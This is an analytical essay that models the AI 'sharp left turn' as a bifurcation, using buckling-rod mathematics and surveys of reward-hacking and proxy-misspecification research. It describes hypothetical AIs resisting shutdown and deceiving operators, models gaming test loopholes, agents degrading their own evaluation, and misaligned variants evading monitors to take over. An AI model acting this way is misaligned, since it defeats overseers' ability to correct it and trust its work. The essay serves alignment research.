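# Modeling the Sharp Left Turn as a Bifurcation of an Agent's Effective Goal

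## What the sharp left turn claims and what a bifurcation is

The sharp left turn is the hypothesis that an advanced AI system's capabilities will at some point generalize far beyond its training, while its alignment will not. Alignment is the fit between what a system pursues and what its developers meant it to pursue. A capability generalizes when it also works on tasks unlike the ones in training. A bifurcation is a much older idea, from the mathematics of systems that change over time. It occurs when a parameter rises smoothly past a threshold and the number or stability of the system's resting states changes. For example, a column under a growing load stays straight until the load passes a threshold, and then it buckles.

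In both the sharp left turn and a bifurcation, a pattern holds over a long range of conditions and fails beyond it, and a person who had seen only that range could easily conclude that the pattern always holds. The question is whether the two are similar enough for the mathematics of bifurcations to help us think about AI.

### The argument from evolution

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He guesses, roughly, that some team will get an AI that generalizes so well that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. Probably nobody will have trained it for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection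 for rocket engineering. He expects the same leap that takes its capabilities into new territory to show that its alignment was shallow all along.

The central analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Our ape ancestors couldn't reason about fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. While they lived as apes, an observer would have had trouble telling those drives apart from a desire for fitness. Humans can reason about fitness, but they mostly still don't act for its sake, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. In the analogy, natural selection stands for the training process, fitness for the objective that developers train on, and hunger and lust for whatever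 goals training actually leaves in the AI.

Soares expects AI to go the same way, and his argument starts with capabilities. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so good capabilities form what he calls an attractor well, which a system can slide into from many starting points with enough training. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes an earlier version of this idea from Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions and that training then corrects whatever produced them. The well leaves the system's goal open (Soares calls it a free parameter), and sliding into the well tends to break existing alignment. For example, an agent that is good at pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, which conflicts with a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

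Soares illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains AIs in video games and simulations, and finds them easy to direct toward objectives described in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for keeping their impact low. It also trains them to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. All of this works, and the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn. The training that stopped it from convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely carries over to the new territory, but the training to accept shutdown does not, and the system begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where that helps.

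None of this relies on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites itself into ever more capable versions. Soares means the kind of generality that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He admits that an AI's good answers to moral questions before the turn are not much evidence either way, so people who doubt the turn now are liable to keep doubting it until it is too late. He names a few things that would shift his view, including a technical understanding of intelligence or seeing systems cross certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he cannot specify the thresholds in advance. A mathematical model would therefore be useful if it gave some sign that people could measure before the turn.

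The analogy with evolution has attracted much criticism, some of it in the comments under Soares's post. One commenter notes that humans are far more successful than other apes by any measure of genetic fitness, which makes them an odd example of optimization gone wrong. Another replies that natural selection did not aim at alignment, whereas developers can. A third says that AI will resemble evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit one of the differences, so the analogy alone cannot be used to distinguish good proposals from bad ones. People also disagree about what natural selection selected for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that fitness is the spread of a trait rather than of the molecules that encode it, so an organism that copied its genome a few extra times per cell would lower its fitness, even though the copying would use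 few extra resources.

Quintin Pope's objection applies most directly to the word "sharp". As Byrnes reports it, humans transmit ideas to one another at a far higher rate than other animals do, and language models already do so too, so there is no reason to expect AI to make a second break like the one that separated humans from apes. Byrnes thinks this leaves out most of what matters. Progress also requires telling good ideas from bad ones and building on the good ones, and an AI with all three abilities could go arbitrarily far past what humans know. He does not consider evolution a great analogy either. Soares says he is summarizing his view of the turn, not arguing for it.

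### Three claims, with the sudden leap optional

An argument in this form is hard to model, because it makes several claims at once. Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, pulled them apart. (Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna; her coauthors were Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong.) They arrived at three:

1. Capabilities will generalize far. Some AI system performs well in many domains for which nobody optimized it during training, and without any tuning for those domains.
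2. Alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this transition, so that developers would need techniques of a different kind.
3. Humans will not manage to intervene, either because they fail to notice in time or because they notice and cannot make progress on alignment fast enough.

Vika and colleagues add two optional claims to the one about capabilities. The first is that capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time. The second is that they do so in a discrete phase transition rather than a continuous rise. Vika and colleagues suggest that such a transition could happen if a system improves steadily at many skills while one weak skill holds the rest back, until something removes the bottleneck. For example, a system that comes to understand its own place in the world, and how its training works, can plan with that knowledge and so get much more out of abilities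 it already had. But the threat model does not require a discrete transition. In a later comment, one coauthor compared the threat model with a more widely shared account of AI risk, which keeps far generalization and failed intervention but drops both optional claims and the strong form of the claim about alignment techniques. The short definition in the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry doesn't mention speed either.

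So the core hypothesis does not include a sudden leap in capability, and a bifurcation model does not need one. In such a model, capability may rise smoothly, and the system's behavior changes qualitatively as a result. How steeply capability rises, and whether it has real discontinuities, is a separate question. The model would mainly explain the claim about alignment techniques, by showing how a technique that worked for a long time could fail without any abrupt change in the surrounding conditions.

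### A rod, a spring and a load

The classic physical example of a bifurcation is a buckling column. Radovitzky and Cordero's *Buckling of Beams*, a lecture for engineering students at MIT, begins with the simplest version, in which a rigid rod stands upright on a hinge, a spring in the hinge resists any tilt, and a load presses down on the top.

The state of a system is the set of numbers needed to predict what it does next. For the rod, the state is its angle θ from the vertical. We assume the rod stands in thick oil, which damps out any swing; otherwise the state would also include its speed. The load P is a parameter, a number set from outside that stays fixed, or changes only slowly, while the rod moves.

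When the rod tilts a little, two torques act on it. The spring turns it back with a torque of kθ, where k is the stiffness of the spring. The load turns it further over with a torque of PL sin θ, where L is the length of the rod, and for small angles sin θ is very nearly θ. The net torque toward the vertical is therefore

(k − PL) θ

and the rod goes back upright as long as k is greater than PL. Suppose that k and L both equal 1, and tilt the rod by 0.1 radian, about 6 degrees. At a load of 0.5 the spring's torque is 0.1 and the load's is 0.05, so the rod returns. At a load of 0.9 it still returns, but with only a fifth of the net torque. At 1.1 the load's torque is the larger one and the rod moves away from the vertical. The threshold is at P = k/L.

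Radovitzky and Cordero point out that the load lowers the stiffness of the whole arrangement until, at the threshold, none is left. The load does not push the rod over, since it exerts no torque on a perfectly upright rod.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances. Below the threshold, the rod's upright position is an attractor. The equilibrium is stable if the rod comes back after a slight push and unstable if it moves further away. Gros, in *Bifurcations and Chaos in Dynamical Systems*, also counts repeating cycles as attractors, so an agent whose behavior never comes to rest could still have one.

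Past the threshold, the upright position is still an equilibrium, since a perfectly balanced rod would stay there, but it is no longer an attractor. Two new attractors appear, one leaning left and one leaning right, at the angles where the spring's torque balances the load's. With the numbers above, they lie about 14 degrees from the vertical when the load is one percent past the threshold, and about 43 degrees when it is ten percent past. Each has its own basin, the set of starting states from which the system ends up there, so a rod that starts slightly left of the vertical ends up leaning left. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors as a parameter passes a threshold. Schöner's definition in *Dynamical systems tutorial* also includes the condition that the dynamics themselves change smoothly throughout. In this example, neither the spring nor the load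 changes abruptly at P = 1.

In the oil, a small tilt shrinks or grows exponentially with time, in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the eigenvalue of the equilibrium. (Structural engineers, Radovitzky and Cordero among them, also use "eigenvalue" for the critical load, which is a different quantity.) For the rod, λ is PL − k divided by the drag of the oil. When λ is negative, it gives the rate at which the tilt dies away, which is fast if λ is far below zero and slow if it is just below. As the load grows, λ rises toward zero. At the threshold λ is exactly zero, and a slightly tilted rod, to a first approximation, stays where it is. Beyond the threshold λ is positive, and a small tilt grows. If the drag is also set to 1, a tilt takes 2 units of time to shrink to 37 percent of its size at a load of 0.5, 10 units at a load of 0.9, and 100 at a load of 0.99.

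A system with many variables has many eigenvalues. All of them must have negative real parts for the equilibrium to be stable, as Gros explains, and a single one with a positive real part makes it unstable.

An attractor can also disappear. Suppose the rod carries a load ten percent above the threshold and leans left, and a gradually increasing force pushes its top to the right. At first the rod leans a little less. When the sideways force reaches about 3 percent of the load, the left-leaning equilibrium merges with an unstable one between it and the vertical. Both disappear, and the rod swings to the right. Schöner calls this a tangent bifurcation and treats it as the simplest kind. Here too, the attractor's eigenvalue rises to zero as the merger approaches.

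### The hypothesis, and what a modeler must supply

Carrying this over to AI takes a few more terms. An agent's effective goal is the outcome that its behavior steers toward across varied starting points, whatever the agent does or does not represent inside itself. The aligned attractor is an attractor at which the effective goal is the one that the developers intended. The capability parameter, c, is a single number that stands for how capable the agent is, and the model treats it as changing slowly. The hypothesis is then:

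*As the capability parameter c rises past a threshold, the aligned attractor loses stability or disappears.*

Capability corresponds to the load. It only has to weaken the agent's net tendency to return to its original goal, without pushing the agent toward any particular bad one. Below the threshold, an agent whose effective goal strays a little comes back. Developers who test it there find what OpenMind found, but they would find the same if there were no threshold.

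Mechanics provides all the inputs to the calculation for the rod, but the modeler has to provide them for an agent. The hypothesis is not testable without the following five things.

1. A state variable, to stand where the angle stands. It needs a definite value at each moment, and a sense in which one value is near another. A modern AI system has billions of internal numbers, so the idea of describing it with one may look hopeless. Schöner cites a result that helps, the center manifold theorem: near a bifurcation, the eigenvalue close to zero picks out a critical direction, and the motion along that direction reproduces the qualitative behavior of the whole. The theorem does not identify the direction in advance, and it applies only where there is a bifurcation to be near.
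2. A parameter. An engineer can raise the load on a column and leave the column alone. More training makes an AI more capable and changes a great many other things about it in the process, so it takes some work to say what c is and what else stays fixed while it rises.
3. A restoring force, meaning whatever pushes the effective goal back toward the intended one after it has strayed. This is the spring. Set k to zero in the formula for the rod and the threshold load is zero too: the rod topples under any load, however light, and there is no stability to lose.
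4. An equation that ties these together, so that the threshold comes out of the calculation. The rod's equation comes from the balance of torques. Schöner describes the reverse procedure, in which the modeler starts from the stable states and how they depend on the parameters, and then picks the simplest equation with the right kind of bifurcation. That is reasonable for a column, since anyone can watch one buckle. With an AI system that nobody has watched take the turn, the modeler would be putting the threshold in by hand.
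5. A measurement. The obvious one is the push and release: disturb the effective goal slightly, time its return, and repeat at several values of c. Real systems will not give the clean picture of the theory, however. Virgin, in *A brief introduction to dynamics (and stability)*, notes that a real strut usually has a preferred direction of buckling, and Radovitzky and Cordero work out the case of a column whose load sits slightly off center, which bends noticeably before the critical load. On the other hand, nobody has to buckle a column to find out when it will buckle. The square of its natural frequency falls along a nearly straight line as the load grows, and reaches zero at buckling, so an engineer can take readings at safe loads and, as Virgin suggests, extrapolate.

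## Deciding what changes: the agent's goal or only its behavior

The state of the rod was an angle that anyone could measure. For an agent, the modeler has to choose whether the state describes the agent's goal or its behavior. An agent that becomes more capable may pursue the same goal in a different way. In that case its goal has not lost stability, even if the change in its behavior is alarming.

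### Reading a goal from behavior

The definition of an effective goal relies on the idea of steering toward an outcome. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) calls a physical system an optimizing system if it tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, even if something disturbs it along the way. He notes that mathematicians call this a system with one or more attractors.

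Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts it in small steps that lower (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps still bring it to 1.41421356. Most code would crash or return a wrong answer. Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can store, which slightly overstates its size. From a negative estimate, the program settles at minus the square root of two, and from a very large one, it overshoots further with every step. A tester who tried only moderate positive numbers would miss both facts. Similarly, people who test an agent learn its effective goal only for the starting points they try.

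A crew building a house is an optimizing system too. If someone takes down a wall at night, the crew puts it back in the morning, whereas a satellite nudged out of its orbit does not return to it.

These are all disturbances to the world, but a bifurcation of the goal concerns disturbances to the goal itself. Flint describes a robot that carries a vase to a chosen spot. If someone moves the vase, the robot fetches it. If someone changes a few bits in the memory that holds the destination, the robot carries the vase to a new place just as reliably, and nothing restores the old destination. Flint calls this property retargetability. So an agent can reliably reach its target despite disturbances to the world, yet if someone changes the target, it stays changed. Higher capability makes the agent better at reaching whatever target it has. For example, a clever robot can get a ball over a barrier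 that would have stopped the ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley on its own.

Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that some writers treat misalignment as a property of an agent's goals and others as a property of its behavior. He uses the first view for simplicity and expects much of his discussion to carry over to the second. It may not carry over in a bifurcation model, because the agent's behavior could have a threshold even if its goal has none.

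### What behavior leaves open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behavior alone does not determine a goal. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. It splits the agent into a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and it is all an observer sees. The paper's first theorem is that any policy is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. One such planner returns that policy no matter what reward function it receives.

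An agent that always accepts shutdown may value accepting and choose the action it values most. It may instead value resisting and always choose the action it values least. Or it may value nothing and accept out of fixed habit. The agent would act the same way in every possible situation under all three explanations, so watching it in more situations cannot show which one is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the perverse explanations can't be dismissed as too contrived, at least when contrivance is measured by the length of the shortest program that outputs an explanation. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, and the explanation from habit is about as short as possible. (This argument is less rigorous than the theorem, since the lengths depend on the programming language.) An observer therefore needs some assumption that can't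 come from watching the agent, for example that the agent is fairly competent.

An agent might accept shutdown at low capability and resist it at high capability. Two explanations fit this behavior perfectly. The agent's reward, and so its goal, may have changed while its planner stayed the same. Or only the planner may have changed, in which case the agent always preferred to stay on and has only recently found a way to do so.

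The definition of the effective goal avoids this problem by assuming the agent is competent enough that the outcomes it reliably brings about are the ones it steers toward. This assumption is reasonable for a strong agent but unreliable for a weak one, which often fails to bring about what it steers toward. The weak agent is also the baseline for judging whether anything changed.

### Training, deployment and successive models

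A state variable also needs a defined timescale. A goal could change during training, while a trained model is in use, or from one model to the next.

During training, the weights change at every step. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tracked these steps in 325 runs in which small language models practiced coding problems through reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The grading had loopholes that allowed reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. They recorded the first step at which a model exploited a loophole in at least half of its attempts. This onset differed between training recipes and even between repeated runs of the same recipe, and models that cheated more at the start did not always reach the threshold sooner.

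Their simulator of these runs has the form a bifurcation model needs, a state and a rule for updating it, but the state describes only behavior and does not include a goal. For each problem, the state gives the probability of a correct solution, a cheat or something else, and the rule updates these probabilities after each batch of attempts. For eight recipes they had not fitted it to, the simulator predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3 percent.

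Behavior may not be enough to serve as a state, because a state has to contain the numbers needed to predict what happens next. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known exploits. The model took 164 steps to reach sustained cheating, a threshold they set at 25 percent of attempts. At about step 180 they switched a copy of the model to the full tests, and its cheating fell from 40 percent to 6 percent within 20 steps, and later to 3 percent. When they brought back the incomplete tests after 80 steps, the copy reached sustained cheating in 22 steps. A low rate of cheating therefore doesn't show how quickly a model would reach sustained cheating if trained on the incomplete tests.

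Beigi and colleagues asked models directly whether a given wrong solution solved the task, whether the tests would accept it anyway, and why. Among models that cheated less than 5 percent of the time, those that answered well were cheating 37 percent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those that answered badly. The copy that had returned to honest work still answered about as well as before. It still knew about the exploit, but that doesn't mean it had a goal of using it, and its behavior followed whichever tests were in force.

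A model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, so a goal that changes during use would have to be held in what the model reads, remembers or writes down. Behavior can drift through these channels. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of single features, and withheld tests that combined those features. The gap between the pass rates on the two sets of tests persisted as the agents revised their code, and in several settings it grew.

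The developer trains a new system for each successive model, and its effective goal is wherever that training run ends up. No single system's goal moves between models, so on this clock it is the training process that can have attractors. The intended goal is an attractor of training at a given capability if runs at that capability end there even when disturbed midway. One can then ask whether it remains an attractor for the next, more capable model. Of the three clocks, this one suits the bifurcation model best, because the goal settles quickly within each run while capability changes slowly from one model to the next.

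### When the goal stays and the best action changes

One proposed plan for surviving a sharp left turn is to find a model with good goals beforehand and rely on it to preserve them. A critic of the plan objects that the danger is a system that keeps exactly the same goals but, as it becomes more capable, finds better ways to satisfy them than doing what people want. Defenders reply that preserving goals includes extending them well to new situations, and that a model that truly aims to be helpful would ask people how to extend them. They concede that this assumes the model has good goals at the start.

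Thorstad recounts a simple case in which an unchanged goal leads to bad results. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it acquired the goal of collecting keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such failures to become rarer, because more capable systems that have seen more environments generalize better, much as people do. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut, and it explained why that would be a mistake. The answer is good evidence that the model knows what people meant, but weaker evidence of what a system would do. Soares had already discounted good answers to moral questions for roughly that reason.

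Soares's analogy with evolution also fits a fixed goal better than a changing one, because we still have most of our ancestors' appetites and have only added some new ways of satisfying them.

We can call this optimum switching, where behavior changes because a different action has become best for an unchanged objective. In a minimal example, an agent chooses between complying, which always yields 1, and defecting, which yields 0.5c − 1, where c is its capability. Defecting yields 0.5 at c = 3 and 1.5 at c = 5. The best action switches at c = 4, where both yield 1.

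An observer would see the agent comply for a long time and then abruptly defect, although everything in the example is smooth. The agent switches because defecting now yields more than complying, which still yields exactly 1. Complying has not become unstable, since the example has no rule for what happens to a disturbed goal and therefore doesn't define stability.

A learning rule would add dynamics. Let x be the probability of defecting, and let training change it in proportion to the advantage of defecting:

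dx/dt = x (1 − x) (0.5c − 2)

Below c = 4, a small probability of defecting shrinks to zero, and above c = 4 it grows. Complying now loses its stability at the threshold, where its eigenvalue, 0.5c − 2, rises to zero as the rod's did. This is a true bifurcation in the agent's behavior. But the payoffs in the equation stay fixed throughout, so finding a bifurcation in behavior doesn't establish one in the goal.

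Whether the effective goal changes in this example depends on how one describes outcomes. If the payoffs are money, "ends up with the most money it can get" fits the agent on both sides of c = 4, but "stays within the rules" fits it on only one. Optimum switching and a loss of goal stability need different remedies. Under optimum switching, a developer can correct the objective or raise the cost of defecting. Raising that cost from 1 to 3 moves the switch from c = 4 to c = 8. If the goal is losing its stability, the developer has to strengthen whatever holds it in place.

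### The sharp transitions of 2022

The experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) comes closest to showing a threshold of this kind. It used small networks in simulated environments, before language-model agents were common. The researchers built nine proxy rewards across four environments, each a measurable substitute for the true reward that developers care about. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They measured capability mainly by the network's parameter count, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment.

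| Environment | Proxy rewards | Proxies that led to low true reward | Sharp transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In the best-described transition, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars. The trained network receives the positions and speeds of its own cars and their neighbors, and sets how hard its cars accelerate or brake. The true reward favors short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. With a small network, the controlled cars merge, and the cars on the highway slow down a little to let them in. With a larger network, the controlled cars stop on the ramp. The highway traffic no longer has to make room, and since it far outnumbers the cars on the ramp, the average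 speed goes up. For example, nine cars at 30 miles per hour and one at rest average 27, more than if all ten slowed to 25. But the people on the ramp never arrive, and the average commute becomes much longer.

The other cases are less dramatic. In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The larger network imposed restrictions much earlier, before there were visible signs of infection, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. In the glucose simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's health risk. The extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, which counts as a failure only if the true reward is the patient's expense. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible correlated with the game's score, because better pilots lived longer and passed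 more checkpoints.

Like larger model size, more training steps on an Atari proxy, finer control in the traffic simulation and more accurate infection data in the COVID simulation tended to lower the true reward. The proxy and the true reward still had a clear positive correlation in most cases, but not in the merging task with average speed as its proxy. A later paper, *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reuses the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments and reports that each proxy correlated with the true reward under an ordinary baseline policy, so a developer who checked only ordinary behavior would have approved all of them.

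Pan and colleagues call the sharp changes phase transitions. In their experiments, however, each network trained on one fixed proxy, and the networks of different sizes were separate agents, so no agent's goal changed as its capability rose. The small and large networks were both rewarded for raising the average speed, and stopping on the ramp would have scored well at any size. Only the large network found it. This is optimum switching, or a closely related case in which the better action existed all along and only became reachable.

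This does not rule out a bifurcation in training. Perhaps training pulls a small network back to merging after a disturbance but no longer does so for a large one. Testing this would require training a large network from the merging policy and seeing which policy it ends up with, which Pan and colleagues did not do.

Later studies disagree even on the direction of the trend. Two of them trained language models against an imperfect judge and scored the results with a better one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both models' true scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the larger model did not over-optimize more. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers four sizes. With a judge that reasons before it scores, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, reached the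 highest peak but declined soonest. It peaked near step 130, the model with 4 billion parameters near step 320, and the two smaller models near the end of the run. The experiment does not identify a mechanism.

In SpecBench, by contrast, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. I think some of it must be incompetence, since a weak model may fail to make features work together without exploiting anything, and that part would shrink as capability grows. None of these three results shows a sharp threshold in capability, let alone in a goal.

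### How more optimization can lower the true reward

Pursuing a fixed proxy can help for a while and then hurt, even without a threshold. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In a small decision problem, a policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a convex region with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

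A two-dimensional example shows what happens. Let the true reward be x and the proxy be x + y, so that their directions are 45 degrees apart. Let the policies fill the region where 2x + y ≤ 3, −2 ≤ y ≤ 3 and x ≥ −2. Optimization starts at (0, 0) and follows the steepest increase in the proxy. It first moves diagonally to (1, 1) on the edge 2x + y = 3, which raises the proxy from 0 to 2 and the true reward from 0 to 1. It then moves up and to the left along the edge to the corner at (0, 3), where the proxy has risen to 3 and the true reward has fallen back to 0.

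The goal does not change at (1, 1). The path bends because it can go no further in its original direction, and the new direction happens to lower the true reward. This drop does not always occur. Karwowski and colleagues tried many small environments with randomly drawn rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments.

The geometry can also produce an abrupt change in the best policy. Suppose we slowly turn the proxy's direction away from the true reward, toward y. At 26 degrees the best corner is (2.5, −2), where the true reward is 2.5. At 27 degrees it is (0, 3), where the true reward is 0. But a reward of this kind has only one peak on a convex region, except at the exact angle of a tie. There is no second attractor where the system could get stuck, so turning the proxy back by a degree brings back the old corner. A real network doesn't climb through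 the space of all policies directly, so its training can settle at any of several points even where the geometry has one peak. A true bifurcation of training therefore remains possible.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that a developer who knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can stop in time. The developer tracks how fast the proxy rises per unit of distance and stops once this rate falls below the greatest possible rate times the sine of the angle. In the example, the sine is 0.71 and the rate along the edge is only 0.32 of the greatest possible, so the rule stops at (1, 1), where the true reward is highest. The developer does not need to measure the true reward during the run. The rule is cautious, and in their experiments it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

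### Thresholds under an unchanged objective

In two theoretical papers from 2026, an agent's behavior changes with its capability while its objective stays the same. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) consider an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, when the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated qualities if the evaluation influences its behavior at all.

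Suppose the developer values two qualities equally, but the evaluation covers only one. Let each quality grow with the square root of the effort spent on it, and let the agent's behavior follow the evaluation and the developer's real aims in equal measure. The covered quality then has a weight of 1 in the agent's effective objective, and the other has a weight of 0.5. The agent maximizes this objective by splitting its effort 80 to 20, while the developer would want 50 to 50. Doubling the effort budget doubles both amounts, so the split stays the same. The proven result therefore doesn't require a capability threshold, and in this example greater capability doesn't make the distortion worse.

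Wang and Huang introduce the threshold through two conjectures. They suppose that an agent can also put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. While its effort budget is small, the agent does best by putting all of it into production. As the budget grows, production brings diminishing returns, and past some critical level the agent does better by putting some effort into degrading the evaluation. Just above that level, more capability might make the developer worse off, which they call a capability trap. They describe the proof as partial and one of its assumptions as only plausible. If they are right, an agent would turn against its evaluators because its budget had grown, even though its objective had not changed. They offer this as an economic account of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while weak and defects once strong.

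Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humans and AI over a fixed stock of resources. The model has a separate parameter for how much the AI cares about humans, which we can set to zero. Such an AI gives humans resources only to keep their help. If it can produce 70 percent as much without human help as with it, it will give up at most 30 percent of the resources. Suppose humans need 20 percent to be as well off as they were before AI, and 10 percent is enough to keep them productive. Then a deal can benefit both sides. Once the AI can produce 90 percent as much on its own, it will give up at most 10 percent, and no such deal exists. The threshold is 80 percent, and the AI is equally indifferent to humans on either side of it. The AI's return on each unit of resources cancels out of the condition, so only its independence from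 human help matters. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that this independence grows with capability.

Mohseni also models a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share to humans, say 0.2. Misaligned variants leave nothing, but monitors catch some of them and take their resources. The monitors come from the same population, so detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants when these are rare, and take everything from those they catch, the tipping point comes when 60 percent of the population is misaligned. Misaligned variants die out below that share and take over above it.

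Mohseni thinks detection may get worse as AI becomes more capable. If the chance of detecting a rare misaligned variant falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the tipping point falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. At a detection chance of 0.2, the tipping point reaches zero and the aligned population is no longer stable, so any small group of misaligned variants can take over. This is a real bifurcation, with a state (the misaligned share), a rule for how that state changes, and a parameter (the chance of detection) that makes the aligned population unstable when it falls far enough. Even here, though, the mix of variants changes while each variant keeps its goal.

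### What a modeler must show

Before modeling a bifurcation of an agent's goal, a modeler has to specify the timescale on which the goal changes and how outcomes will be described. The description must cover options that only a capable agent has. In the merging experiment, recording whether the car joins the highway would have shown a change of goal, but recording whether the average speed is high would not.

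The modeler then has to show that no single objective explains the agent's behavior on both sides of the threshold. This requires an assumption about how competently the agent chooses at each level of capability, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without one, any objective can fit the behavior if paired with a suitable planner. The modeler should also compare weak and strong agents on the same options, because a weak agent that defects as soon as someone shows it how probably had the same goal all along. The merging experiment fails this test because one proxy explains the behavior of both networks.

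Finally, the modeler needs evidence that the goal returns after a disturbance when the system is below the threshold and fails to return when the system is above it. Slower recovery of good behavior would not be enough, because in the learning example a small probability of defecting also shrinks more slowly as c approaches 4, even though the payoffs never change. The modeler would have to disturb the objective itself while keeping the agent's options fixed, and find that something restores the objective.

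## Choosing the capability parameter and stating what is continuous

To compare weak and strong agents, a modeler has to give each one a value of the capability parameter c. Treating capability as a parameter assumes that it is one number, that somebody sets it from outside, that it varies smoothly, and that it changes slowly relative to how fast the effective goal returns to equilibrium. The capability of an AI system meets none of these conditions completely, whereas the load on a rod easily meets all four.

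### Capability as one number

Pretraining loss is a leading candidate for c. During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

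OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use this number to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

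Loss covers only the first stage of training, however. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates his comparison of loss with an index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
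|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet o1 and o3 are more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found the same thing in 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, capability rose by 6.9 index points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight reasoning models.

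A combined index doesn't fully solve the problem, because the threshold may depend on only one of the capabilities in it. Suppose c is the sum of knowledge and planning skill, and the aligned attractor loses stability when planning skill passes 2. An agent with knowledge 3 and planning skill 1 is below the threshold, while an agent with knowledge 1 and planning skill 3 is above it, even though both have c = 4. With two capabilities, the threshold is a curve in a plane, and the value of c at which an agent crosses it depends on how the developer increases the two capabilities.

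One number is enough to measure capability as long as planning skill rises with knowledge in the same way in every model. If planning skill were always a third of knowledge, the threshold would stay at c = 8 until someone changed the training recipe. OpenAI changed it with o1, which has the same loss as GPT-4o but a much higher index. A limit on loss could also lead developers to change the recipe. According to oaoage, Anthropic fears that a cap would push them toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

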